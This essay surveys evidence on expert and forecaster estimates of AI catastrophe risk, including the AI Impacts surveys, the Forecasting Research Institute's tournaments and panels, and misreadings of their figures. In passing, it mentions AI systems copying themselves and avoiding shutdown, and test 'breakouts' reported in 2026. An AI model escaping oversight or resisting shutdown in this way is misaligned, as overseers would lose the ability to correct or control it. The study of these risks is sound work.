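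In July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies, including OpenAI's chief scientist and co-founders of Anthropic, asked the US government to support tools for "deliberately pacing" AI development. Lichtenberg counts their letter among the warnings that preceded Coxon's. The signatories endorsed having a way to slow down, but they may disagree about when to use it. Their number is impressive mainly because of where they work. It does not measure what share of staff agreed, since some employees will not have seen the letter and others may have feared for their jobs.

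A missing name is even harder to interpret than a signature. Someone may decline to sign because they think the risk is small, or because they agree about the risk but reject the proposed remedy, dislike a phrase, or never sign group letters. Jason Wolfe's post shows that a person can be frightened by the pace of AI and still have no probability of extinction in mind. Unless people who decline explain why, their absence should not count as a prediction of a benign outcome.

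## Surveying AI researchers

Survey organisers write to everyone in a chosen group, so they don't have to rely on people who chose to speak up. But many people don't reply, and those who do can only answer the question they are asked.

### How to run one, and what can go wrong

A survey's results can depend largely on whom the organisers ask, and neither authors at leading AI conferences nor full-time AI safety researchers are obviously the right group. Conference authors know how the technology works, but many work on narrow problems and have rarely thought about human extinction. Safety researchers have thought about it a great deal, but many took the job because they were already worried.

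Some of the people on the list also don't answer. This does no harm if they think much like those who do, but otherwise it can badly skew the results. For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues contacted researchers in 2023, and 15% replied. On one question, 47% of those who answered put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI at 10% or more. If none of the missing 85% shared that view, the share among everyone contacted would be about 7%. If all of them did, it would be about 92%. Both extremes are absurd, but ruling them out takes evidence about the people who didn't reply, which a longer mailing list would not provide.

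Seemingly trivial changes in wording can change answers substantially. Grace and colleagues asked half their respondents how many years it would take to reach a 50% chance of machines that beat humans at every task. The combined answer was 17 years. They asked the other half how likely such machines were within 10, 20 and 40 years, and those answers implied a 50% chance after 34 years. Pooling both halves gave a 50% chance by 2047. An occupation is little more than a set of tasks, yet when the survey asked about machines that could do every occupation, the date was 2116.

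Question order matters because earlier questions can affect how people answer later ones. Someone who has just rated the danger of deepfakes may answer a question about extinction differently from someone who sees that question first. Organisers can reduce this effect by varying the order between respondents. They also have to choose how to summarise the answers, and a median, a mean and a count of people above some threshold can each give a different impression of the same replies.

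### From 2012 to 2024

The philosophers Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom ran an influential early poll in 2012 and 2013, published as *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016). They wrote to participants in conferences on the philosophy of AI, participants in AGI conferences, members of a Greek AI association, and the hundred most-cited authors in the field. Of 549 people, 170 replied. On average, they gave an 18% probability that machines able to do most human jobs would turn out extremely badly for humanity, an outcome described in the question as an existential catastrophe. Among the most-cited authors, the average was 8%. The largest group of respondents came from the AGI conferences, so the 18% figure depended a good deal on whom Müller and Bostrom had invited.

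AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, California, has since tried to avoid this by inviting authors at leading AI conferences to take its survey, regardless of their reputation or interest. Katja Grace has led the survey four times, in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. People usually cite the 2023 round, which the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* published in October 2025.

The results of the 2024 round are harder to find. AI Impacts' *FAQ*, which defends the survey's methods and discusses a rival study from 2025, still described them as "coming soon". Anyone quoting the 2023 figures as the latest should check whether the newer ones have appeared. The 2023 answers are in any case three years old, and AI has advanced very fast since then.

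### What researchers answered in 2023

Grace and colleagues collected the names of everyone who had published in 2022 at five leading conferences or in one leading journal, and found working email addresses for 18,459 of them. They described the topic in the invitation as "the future of AI progress" and did not mention risk. In a pilot, they offered $50 to one group of about a thousand people and nothing to another group of the same size. The group offered money responded at a substantially higher rate, so they extended the offer to everybody. They received 2,778 responses.

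Each respondent answered a random selection of the questions, which kept the survey to about 16 minutes. Almost all received one of three questions about the probability of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". In the general version, the cause was "future AI advances". In another, it was "human inability to control future advanced AI systems". The third was the general version with "within the next 100 years" added.

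The survey also asked everyone a broader question. Respondents had to assume that machines would eventually do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and divide 100% probability among five kinds of long-run effect on humanity. The worst was "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". The medians and means below come from AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), and the shares from Grace and colleagues.

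| What respondents gave a probability for | Answers | Median | Mean | Share giving 10% or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI advances cause extinction or similar disempowerment | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% | 47% |
| Inability to control AI causes it | 661 | 10% | 19.4% | 51% |
| AI advances cause it within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% | 41% |
| Effect of human-level machines is "extremely bad" | 2,704 | 5% | 9% | 38% |

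The answers are skewed by high estimates, so the means are far above most of the medians. The medians also make the difference between the general question and the question about control look larger than it was. People tend to answer in round numbers such as 5% and 10%, so a small change in the share of higher answers can double the median. On the general question, 47% of respondents gave at least 10%, and the median was 5%. On the question about control, 51% gave at least 10%, and the median was 10%.

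Some of the answers are inconsistent. An inability to control AI is only one way AI advances could cause extinction, so it can't be a more likely cause than all of them combined, yet respondents' mean estimate for it was higher. Different people answered the two questions, so chance may account for part of the gap. Naming a specific cause probably also raised the estimates by making the outcome easier to imagine.

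The broader question produced a larger inconsistency. Its respondents had to assume that human-level machines would arrive, which should, if anything, make an AI catastrophe more likely. But they gave "extremely bad" outcomes a mean of 9%, while largely the same people averaged 14% to 19% on the questions about extinction and disempowerment. Perhaps they gave the worst outcome less because they had to divide 100% among five outcomes. People can quote 9% or 19.4% from the same survey, depending on whether they want a low or a high figure, so a fair citation includes the question.

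### Researchers' hopes

The same respondents gave higher probabilities to benign outcomes.

| Long-run effect of human-level machines on humanity | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| Extremely good, for example people soon living far better lives | 10% | 23% |
| More good than bad | 25% | 29% |
| Roughly neutral | 20% | 21% |
| More bad than good | 15% | 18% |
| Extremely bad, for example extinction | 5% | 9% |

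The means add up to 52% for the two good outcomes and 27% for the two bad ones. (The medians don't add up to 100%, and don't have to, because a different person may be in the middle for each outcome.) Grace and colleagues found that 68% of respondents thought good outcomes more likely than bad. Of these optimists, 48%, or about a third of all respondents, still gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome. Of the pessimists, 59% gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely good outcome. Journalists who sort researchers into doomers and optimists therefore misdescribe many of them.

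The median probability that respondents gave to an extremely good outcome fell from 20% in 2016 to 10% in 2022 and stayed there in 2023. The median for an extremely bad outcome was 5% in all three rounds. The share of respondents who gave at least 10% to an extremely bad outcome fell from 48% in 2022 to 38% in 2023, even though ChatGPT appeared and public warnings multiplied between those rounds. The 2022 round covered only two of the conferences, but that probably doesn't explain the fall, since respondents from those two conferences answered much like everyone else in 2023.

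### "5% of researchers expect extinction"

People often misreport the survey as finding that 5% of researchers expect extinction. In fact, the median researcher gave extinction a *probability* of 5%. Suppose a hundred researchers each put the chance of extinction at 5%. The median would be 5%, but none of them would expect extinction. Now suppose five are certain of it and the other 95 think it impossible. Then 5% of researchers would expect extinction, but the median would be zero. The misreading turns a mild worry that many researchers share into a strong belief held by a small fringe. People make a similar mistake with the survey's dates when they report a 10% chance of human-level machines by 2027 as "10% of researchers say 2027".

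A more accurate claim is that about half of AI researchers see at least a 10% chance of human extinction. That is roughly right for two of the questions, but the share was 41% on the question with a 100-year limit and 38% on the broader question. The claim also leaves out disempowerment, which the questions combined with extinction, so the results don't show how much of each answer was for extinction alone. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* notes that headlines in January 2024 made the same omission when they announced a 5% chance that AI "could wipe out humanity".

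An accurate sentence would be: "In a 2023 survey of researchers who had published at leading AI venues, the median respondent gave a 5% probability to AI causing human extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of power." It is long, but each part prevents a misunderstanding.

### Leading questions

Thomas Dietterich, a computer scientist and former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, thought the questions were leading and refused to take part, according to Scientific American. Other critics complain that the survey treats researchers as if they had special insight into the future.

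Dietterich has a point about some of the wording. Respondents to the broader question must assume that human-level machines will exist, and its only example of an extremely bad effect is extinction. Someone who had never considered extinction is prompted to think about it and then has to enter a probability, and 0% can feel overconfident.

AI Impacts replies that it tested the questions on people who talked through their thinking, and that it asks about the same topic in several ways to see whether the answers change. In 2023, the median answer to each of the four versions was 5% or 10%. Half the respondents also answered questions about everyday risks, such as misinformation and inequality, before the survey mentioned extinction. This is good evidence that no single phrase created the result, but weaker evidence against Dietterich's broader worry, because every version raises extinction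 instead of letting respondents bring it up themselves.

Grace and colleagues describe a 2019 survey in which an independent team used much the same scale and got a lower figure. The team surveyed authors at two of the same conferences, and 524 of 2,652 people took part. The median probability was 2% for an extremely bad outcome and 20% for an extremely good one. Surveys of AI researchers therefore don't always give a median of 5% for an extremely bad outcome, though it is hard to say whether the difference came from the year, the sample or the rest of the questionnaire.

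### Who didn't reply

A response rate of 15% is ordinary for this sort of survey, though it sounds low. AI Impacts cites an analysis that found a median rate of 26% across 199 surveys and an expected rate of about 10% for surveys sent to more than 20,000 people. A typical rate does not show that the sample is representative, since typical surveys can also be biased, but the organisers offer more direct evidence on that question.

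The survey team looked up public information on samples of respondents and non-respondents. People who worked in industry were 61% as common among respondents as among non-respondents, and women were about two-thirds as common. Authors with over 1,000 citations were 69% as likely to respond as people on the list generally. But seniority made little difference to the answers. Among all respondents, 58% gave at least a 5% chance of an extremely bad outcome, compared with 56% of those with more than 10,000 citations. The figure was somewhat lower, at 48%, among people who had spent at least 20 years in their field.

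More worryingly, people frightened of AI may have been keener to answer, but few respondents seem to fit that description. Only 10.3% said they had thought "a great deal" about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. AI Impacts also found that the median probability of extinction or disempowerment was 5% among people who had given the topic little or very little thought, the same as for the whole sample. I find this the most convincing reply, because people who have barely thought about a subject are unlikely to fill in a survey to promote it.

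It doesn't account for people on the other side, like Dietterich, who don't respond because they object to the exercise. AI Impacts mentions a tiny informal poll suggesting that they could be about 10% of non-respondents. If so, and if they would all have answered zero while the other non-respondents resemble the people who replied, the true median would be at about the 45th percentile of the recorded answers, which AI Impacts says is still 5%. The median doesn't change because so many people chose exactly 5%. The mean and the share of answers above 10% would both fall by about a twelfth, so that share would drop from 47% to about 43% on the general question.

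Critics also point to the funding, which came from Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, both known for supporting work on AI risk. AI Impacts answers that funding for such surveys is easy to find, and that it spent much of the money on paying respondents, in order to reduce bias. Funders' interests are a reason to read the questions closely, and both the questions and the anonymised answers are public.

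### Whether researchers can forecast

Even a perfect sample would show only what researchers believe. Grace and colleagues give two reasons for the doubts about accuracy that Shendruk quoted: respondents disagreed so widely on many questions that most of them must be far from the truth, and their answers changed with the wording of the questions. Experts in other fields have also forecast badly, and studying machine learning gives people little practice at forecasting.

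Respondents may also overstate very small probabilities. Somebody who thinks extinction very unlikely may write 5% but accept one in a million if shown the difference. This happens with the public, whose answers in one study differed almost a millionfold depending on how researchers asked. Grace and colleagues suggest that quantitative training may protect AI researchers from this problem. They add that respondents who had thought a lot about the question gave a higher median, 9% rather than 5%, which suggests that careful thought doesn't shrink the number. But the median may be higher because worried people think about the question more.

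The organisers still defend asking researchers for forecasts. Governments that speed AI up or slow it down are already relying on a guess about the future, and AI Impacts argues that the guesses of many informed people are often better than one official's unstated guess. It also says the results disprove the common claim that nobody who works in AI worries about extinction. The survey is strong evidence on that point, because respondents only had to report their opinions, not be right. The 5% figure deserves much less confidence as an estimate of the danger itself. AI Impacts itself says to treat the forecasts as rough, and to respond with closer analysis rather than act on the exact numbers.

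### Asking differently

A team at University College London (UCL) asked researchers an open question, "What worries you most about AI?", and sorted the written answers by hand. More than 4,000 researchers in over 90 countries took part. *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* (Karanam) gives the team's conclusion in its subtitle, "Our survey suggests not".

This finding and Grace's could both be true, even of the same person, though they seem to conflict. A researcher who thinks extinction has a 5% chance and AI-made propaganda is certain to get worse might well name propaganda as her greatest worry. In Grace's 2023 survey, 86% of respondents thought the spread of false information deserved substantial or extreme concern over the next thirty years, more than for any of the other ten scenarios. An open question measures what comes to mind first. Because it doesn't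 mention extinction, it answers Dietterich's objection, but it can't show how likely respondents think extinction is. The UCL survey also had a response rate of only 4%, according to AI Impacts, and appears to have excluded a fifth of the completed questionnaires. AI Impacts is defending its own survey, but a response rate that low does leave more room for bias.

A 2022 survey of 327 researchers in computational linguistics, the study of language by computer, asked whether it was plausible that AI decisions could cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war. About 36% agreed. IFLScience reported that some who disagreed objected to the comparison with nuclear war and said they would accept a milder version of the statement, so the 36% may understate serious concern. The figure can also overstate concern, because people can call a catastrophe plausible without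 assigning it any particular probability, and one as bad as a nuclear war need not kill everyone.

Respondents give more optimistic answers when the question is vaguer. When a 2023 survey asked 216 computer science professors where "we will land with AI in the end", 72% were somewhat or extremely optimistic and 17% were pessimistic. The optimistic share is close to the 68% of Grace's respondents who thought good outcomes more likely than bad. Someone could give either answer and still put the chance of catastrophe at 5%.

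### Asking different people

The clearest evidence that estimates depend on who is surveyed comes from a summit for leaders in reducing existential risk. In February 2026, 59 attendees gave answers they agreed to make public. Their median probability of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 was 25%, and the mean was 34%. The closest question in the 2023 survey, which asked about the next 100 years, had a median of 5% and a mean of 14.4%. The two questions describe nearly the same outcome, and the summit question covers a shorter period, so the wording can explain little of the fivefold gap between the medians.

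The two groups answered more than two years apart, and faster progress in AI may have raised everyone's estimate in the meantime. But most of the gap probably comes from who attended the summit. Only people who have devoted much of their working lives to catastrophic risk get invited to such a summit, and few would do that work if they thought the danger was tiny. They also know the arguments far better than the average conference author. That expertise is a reason to listen to them, but 25% isn't the view of "AI experts" in general, and anyone who cites the figure should say whose estimate it is.

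Interviews reach fewer people than surveys but let them explain their reasons. In August and September 2025, interviewers spoke to 25 leading researchers from universities and from companies including Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. Twenty of them named automating AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks. The danger is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, which then do the same. In 2023, Grace and colleagues had asked about a similar argument, that if AI did nearly all research, technological progress could speed up more than tenfold within five years. Of the 299 people who answered, 29% thought the argument likely to be broadly correct, 24% gave it about an even chance and 47% thought it unlikely.

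The interviewers sought out prominent people close to the work, and someone can call a possibility one of the gravest risks while thinking it less likely than not. The result of 20 out of 25 therefore does not represent "80% of AI researchers", and it does not show that opinion moved from 29% to 80%.

Other surveys have included people who do not build AI. The University of Queensland's *Global experts assess risk of AI catastrophes* (2026) describes a survey of 272 experts from industry, academia, government and the wider community, run with researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. It was a Delphi study, in which experts typically answer in rounds and can revise their views after seeing a summary of the others' answers. This helps people correct oversights but makes their final answers less independent. The experts rated each risk under two scenarios, and MIT Sloan reports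 that they rated the catastrophic risks far above the standard thresholds for a tolerable risk. Such thresholds are very low for events that could kill large numbers of people, so an expert who thinks a catastrophe quite unlikely could still judge it intolerable.

For *AI and the Future of National Security*, Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues (2026) surveyed national security practitioners about AI in military work, cybersecurity, intelligence, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. Mauro (2026) explains in *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence* that the aim was to learn how respondents weigh dangers such as losing control of advanced AI against the strategic pressure to deploy it. They are better placed than researchers who publish at AI conferences to judge whether an army would keep a risky system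 running because its rival had one, but they have to rely on others to judge whether a future model would try to escape oversight.

*AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, November 2026) reported that more than half of the AI researchers questioned in the most recent survey favoured slowing or stopping the development of frontier AI (the most capable systems). In 2023 Grace and colleagues asked 675 people what rate of progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic for humanity. About 35% chose a slower rate, 27% the current one and 38% a faster one.

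These two figures can't establish that researchers have changed their minds, though many may have after the events of 2026. Grace's respondents could not choose stopping as an answer, and they had to assume that any change of speed would affect all projects equally. A researcher might support a worldwide slowdown but oppose one that bound only her own country, while someone who distrusts global agreements might do the reverse. The samples may also differ. Before repeating "more than half of AI researchers", a careful speaker would find out who ran the newer survey, who was invited, how many replied and which options they had to choose from.

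## Asking forecasters, human and machine

Like those surveys, a forecasting exercise asks people for probabilities. Its organisers attach each probability to a defined event with a deadline so that someone can check it later, whereas nobody will ever check the survey answers. They also usually reward accuracy, ask forecasters for written reasons, and record how well each person has done.

The definitions can be pedantically strict. In spring 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel when the US, the UK or the EU would restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds. On 12 June, just after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) explains that this did not count because Anthropic had already released both models. Someone who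 had predicted only a crackdown on AI could have claimed to be right.

A common way to score forecasts is to square the gap between the probability and the result, counting an event that happens as 1 and one that doesn't as 0. A forecaster who gave 80% to an event gets a penalty of 0.04 if it happens and 0.64 if it doesn't. Over many questions, forecasters who want a low total do best by stating what they believe. The method works poorly for rare disasters, though. If nothing happens, a forecast of 1% gets a penalty of 0.0001 and a forecast of 0.1% gets 0.000001, so it would take hundreds of such questions to tell which forecaster was better. Also, no one could ever collect a prize or a bet for correctly predicting extinction.

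### The 2022 tournament

The institute's largest attempt to get round these problems was the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022. The participants were 89 superforecasters and 80 experts on dangers such as AI, nuclear war and disease. Only about 30 of the experts specialised in AI. (A summary by Hadshar and the institute swaps the numbers of superforecasters and experts, but its own table has 88 superforecasters answering the AI questions.)

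Over the tournament's four stages, participants made individual forecasts with written reasons, then refined both in teams. Each team wrote up its members' main arguments. The institute offered prizes for reasons that made other people's forecasts more accurate. For deadlines after 2030, it used reciprocal scoring, in which participants also predicted the other experts' and superforecasters' forecasts and scored better the closer they came. The hope is that people who predict others' forecasts well also predict events well. Some evidence supports this over short periods, but nobody knows whether it holds over decades.

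These were the median probabilities that AI would cause each outcome. Extinction included any fall in the human population to below 5,000.

| Outcome and group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global catastrophe, superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| Global catastrophe, AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Extinction, superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| Extinction, AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

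The AI experts thought extinction by 2100 was about eight times as likely as the superforecasters did. Neither outcome covers disempowerment that leaves most people alive, so someone who expected AI to take power without mass death should have given low answers to both questions. The 3% is therefore not directly comparable with the 5% median in the 2023 survey of researchers, which counted disempowerment.

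The superforecasters put the chance of a global catastrophe from any cause by 2100 at 9%, and thought nuclear weapons nearly twice as likely as AI to cause one. But when the institute asked both groups how they would divide an extra $10,000 among efforts to reduce existential risks, both gave the largest share to efforts on AI.

The two groups disagreed about more than when powerful AI would arrive. In a survey after the tournament, participants assumed that somebody would build AGI by 2070 and gave a new probability of extinction by 2100. The superforecasters' median rose from 0.225% to 1% and the AI experts' from 2% to 6%, so the experts' median was still six times as high. (The starting figures differ from the table because not everyone answered.)

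People who did well at reciprocal scoring tended to give lower figures. The top fifth of superforecasters put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.088%, and the top fifth of AI experts put it at 0.24%. This is only weak support for the low figures, partly because the top fifth of AI experts was five people. The superforecasters also scored higher because they were better at predicting one another, but they were no better than the experts at predicting what experts would say. Predicting one another is easier in a small community whose members have spent years discussing forecasts together.

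### Why debate changed so few minds

Few participants, even among the most active, changed their minds, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*. In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) say this would be puzzling if people were methodically weighing evidence about the distant future, but less so if they look for evidence that confirms what they already believe, and do so more freely when events are unlikely to embarrass them. Consistent with this, the participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the long run but not for the short run. They also overestimated how worried everyone else was about the long run. The difference between their long-run and short-run forecasts doesn't prove bias, however, since anyone who sincerely thought the danger was decades away would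 forecast the same way.

Some participants blamed the format. In a comment on the announcement, one recalled that feedback often took more than a week to arrive, after he had forgotten the details. He also said his team was a dozen mostly anonymous usernames. Another doubted that comment threads were suited to such complex subjects and had wanted to set up calls.

The experts were also an unusual group. About 42% had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Effective altruism is a movement that has long treated AI as one of the main threats to humanity. Half of the experts dropped out, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters. Like the summit attendees in the last section, the experts who gave the 3% figure had a particular interest in catastrophe, and many AI specialists might have given a different figure.

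### How the short-range forecasts turned out

By September 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute knew the outcomes of 38 of the tournament's 172 questions. The best-known was about the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school-age mathematicians. AI systems reached gold-medal standard in July 2025, an outcome to which superforecasters had given a probability of 2.3% and experts 8.6%. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that both groups also underestimated how well language models would do on three standard tests.

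| What happened | Superforecasters' probability | Experts' probability |
|---|---|---|
| Gold standard at the olympiad in 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Score on MATH, a set of competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU, an exam in many academic subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |

Superforecasters and experts were almost equally accurate across all the questions on which the institute compared them. This table shows that superforecasters underestimated AI progress by more than the experts did, which could be cited as a reason to dismiss their low estimates of AI risk. But the experts did worse on green technology. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, and superforecasters expected $4.50, while the true figure was $7.50.

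Both groups of forecasters easily beat a sample of educated members of the public. As individuals, though, they failed to beat two mechanical rules, which were to predict no change and to extend the existing trend. Those rules did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events that did not happen. The median of everyone's forecasts was far more accurate than a typical individual's forecasts, which is a good reason to quote a group's median instead of the forecast of its most famous member.

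The institute had hoped to use short-range accuracy to work out whose long-range estimates to trust. It found no significant correlation between how well people had forecast 2024 and how worried they were about 2100.

The olympiad result should still change how people use the tournament's figures, which date from 2022 and reflect expectations about AI progress that have proved too low. A superforecaster who now accepts that AGI will arrive by 2070 might move from 0.2% to about the 1% that the group gave under that assumption. That estimate would be five times as high but still well below the experts' 6%, because someone who underestimated how quickly machines would learn mathematics is not necessarily wrong about whether machines would kill everyone.

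More of the tournament's questions resolve in 2030, including whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%. We will learn much less from the forecasts of catastrophe. Suppose someone in 2022 thought the risk of catastrophe by 2030 was equally likely to be the superforecasters' 0.01% or the AI experts' 0.35%. If 2030 passes without a catastrophe, that person's confidence in the superforecasters' figure should rise only from 50% to about 50.1%, because both groups thought a catastrophe very unlikely. Some critics conclude that no forecast of this kind can be sound, an objection discussed in the next section.

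Forecasters can do better on AI when the deadline is close. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* looked at forecasts for the end of 2025. The median forecast for FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems, was 40%, and the best system scored 40.7%. The largest miss was on Cybench, a test of hacking skills, where the median was 20 percentage points too low. Famous achievements remain harder to predict. AI has solved one of the Millennium Problems, a short list of famous open questions in mathematics. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, recalls that in the summer of 2026, before this happened, top forecasters gave it only a 5% chance of happening by the end of the year.

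### Eleven sceptics and eleven worried experts

In April and May 2023 the institute held a smaller, more intense debate. It recruited 22 people because they disagreed, as Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues explain in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*. The sceptics were nine superforecasters and two experts. The concerned group consisted of experts recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and by others in effective altruism. The two groups' figures show how far apart two camps can be, but do not represent any wider group.

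The project lasted eight weeks. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on it and the median concerned participant 31, and by the end each side could summarise the other's arguments well. The sceptics' median probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. But many participants said the arguments they had heard were not why they changed their forecasts.

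The two sides agreed on more than you might guess from those figures. Both thought it very likely that somebody would build AI that outperforms humans in more than 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100, with medians of 90% for the sceptics and 88% for the concerned group. Rosenberg and colleagues also asked about bad outcomes from AI over the next thousand years, counting very low well-being and large falls in population as well as extinction. The sceptics' median was 30% and the concerned group's was 40%. A sceptic who gave 0.12% for this century could therefore be quite pessimistic about AI in the long run, and many sceptics considered their own forecasts worryingly high.

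Much of the disagreement was about speed. The concerned group expected AI to displace humans in 2045 as the main force shaping the future, while the sceptics expected this in 2450. The groups also disagreed about how often AI systems would develop goals that lead to extinction, how hard it would be for even a very advanced system to kill every human, and how well society would respond.

The two groups' disagreement rested on different starting assumptions. Sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly, which makes a rapid extinction unlikely. The concerned group started from what humans did to large mammals on most continents, and reasoned that a more intelligent species tends to be fatal to less intelligent ones. They were also more willing to trust theoretical arguments with several steps. One reader of the study suggested that this might have little to do with temperament, because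 anyone who predicts a break with history has to explain it at length, while a sceptic can point out that it has never happened. Another replied that long arguments about the future are usually wrong, and that a good one should have persuaded a group with such a strong forecasting record. Both points are fair, though the second would be stronger if the superforecasters' record had included more questions about unprecedented events.

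Participants also looked for cruxes, meaning questions that would be settled by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds the most. One of the best was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, or a similar group would find that AI had developed dangerous abilities such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. Rosenberg and colleagues calculated that the answer to a question like this would, on average, close only about 5% of the gap, or 1.2 of 22.7 percentage points.

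The sceptics said that theory had not changed their views but that real demonstrations would. The breakouts that OpenAI and Anthropic announced in summer 2026 are the sort of evidence they had in mind, though breaking out of a test is easier for a system than surviving a determined attempt to shut it down. It would be worth asking the same 22 people again.

### What today's panel expects

The institute now runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which it launched with 339 experts from computer science, the AI industry, economics and policy, along with superforecasters and members of the public. The panel answers new questions roughly every month. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* explains that in the eighth wave, members answered a question from 2025 for a second time, so readers can see whether opinion has moved without worrying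 that the sample has changed.

In the ninth wave, from 19 May to 10 June 2026, panel members gave the probability that AI would cause a global catastrophe under slow and rapid progress by 2030. Slow progress meant that AI was still only a capable assistant to human workers, while rapid progress meant that it matched or surpassed the best humans at mental and physical tasks. These are the experts' medians, with their overall forecasts in between.

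| Assumption about AI progress | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| None | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

Rapid progress makes the forecast risk five times as high for 2050 and 2100, and more than twelve times as high for 2030. Optimists and pessimists agreed in their written reasons that faster progress leaves society less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether a disaster would reach the threshold of a tenth of humanity, because some expected smaller disasters to lead to protective rules first.

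A speaker can honestly quote 2%, 5% or 10% as the experts' figure for 2100, as long as they also state the assumption behind it. The slow scenario already looks out of date in some fields, because an AI system that solves a Millennium Problem is more than an assistant. But the rapid scenario also requires machines that match people at physical work, and progress on that has been less dramatic.

The experts put the chance of a global catastrophe from any cause by 2100 at 10%, or 15% if AI progress is rapid. The Forecasting Research Institute also calculated how much of the total risk each person attributed to AI. The median was about 30% under slow progress and 67% under rapid progress. Experts who attributed a large share to AI argued that it is becoming so entangled with everything else that it's hard to imagine a catastrophe without it. If they are right, the figures for AI partly measure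 how widespread it will be, and include wars or epidemics in which it played some part.

The panel's median expert gave a 62% chance of a much smaller disaster by the end of 2050, in which an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do at least $100 billion of damage. Superforecasters said 70% and the public 35%. Forecasters most often expected the disaster to come from errors that AI introduced into critical infrastructure, or from cyberattacks. Neither requires AI to escape anyone's control, so the 62% is not evidence for a high p(doom), although a headline about a "major AI disaster" could give that impression.

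The size of the disaster also helps explain why the Delphi study of 272 experts in the last section sounds so much more alarming. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* reports that these experts gave 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk at least a 10% chance of catastrophic outcomes within five years. *Prioritizing risks from AI*, a post by the study's team, defines catastrophic as more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in financial losses, while the institute's threshold for a global catastrophe is over 800 million deaths. Even so, the Delphi experts seem gloomier. The panel gave a one-in-four chance that its smaller disaster, if it happened at all, would happen by 2031. Combined with the 62%, that makes roughly 15% for any such event, whereas the Delphi experts gave 10% or more to each of 18 risks.

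### A share of votes that looked like a probability

To combine the slow and rapid figures into an overall risk, a reader needs to know how likely rapid progress is. The panel's experts were asked what percentage of panel members would, at the end of 2030, choose "rapid" as the best description of the progress made. The panel's first report, in November 2025, stated that the average expert gave a 23% chance to rapid AI progress by 2030. Readers on the Effective Altruism Forum pointed out that nobody had asked the experts for that probability.

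These can be very different numbers. Someone who was sure that progress would not be rapid, but who expected a quarter of the panel to misjudge it, should have answered 25%. Someone who thought rapid progress was 20% likely, and who expected 90% of the panel to choose "rapid" if it happened and 10% if it didn't, should have answered 0.2 × 90% + 0.8 × 10%, or 26%. Their answers are almost the same, although only the second person thought rapid progress was possible.

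The institute sensibly asked about votes so that the answers could later be scored, since nobody can settle objectively whether progress has been "rapid". It corrected the wording, and the report now gives 23% as the share of panel members whom the average expert expects to choose the rapid scenario. The correction can't recover the missing probability. At least one superforecaster admitted misreading the question, and others probably did too. Multiplying the 23% by the 10% risk under rapid progress would therefore produce a number with no clear meaning.

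### Forecasts of benefits

In the tenth wave, from 16 June to 7 July 2026, the same panel forecast what people stand to gain. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* gives these expert medians.

| Measure | Recent level | If AI progress is slow | If AI progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly deaths from tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria, in 2050 | 2.5 million | 1.65 million | 500,000 |
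| US life expectancy in 2100 | 79 years | 85 years | 95 years |

If AI progressed rapidly, experts also expected advanced economies to grow by 5% a year in 2050, compared with about 2% over the past two decades. They expected developing economies to grow by close to 6%, a rate those countries averaged in the 2000s without AI. Some respondents feared that AI and robots would bring manufacturing back to rich countries, leaving poorer ones unable to develop through it as they have in the past.

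Forecasters did not expect people to become much more satisfied with their lives. On a scale from 0 to 10, people worldwide rated their lives at an average of 5.44 in 2025. Most of the median forecasts for 2040 were between 5.5 and 5.6, whatever the speed of AI progress, and none was above 6.1. Respondents noted that the 2008 financial crisis and the COVID-19 pandemic had hardly moved the global average, so the small forecast changes may be due more to the measure than to the expected effects of AI.

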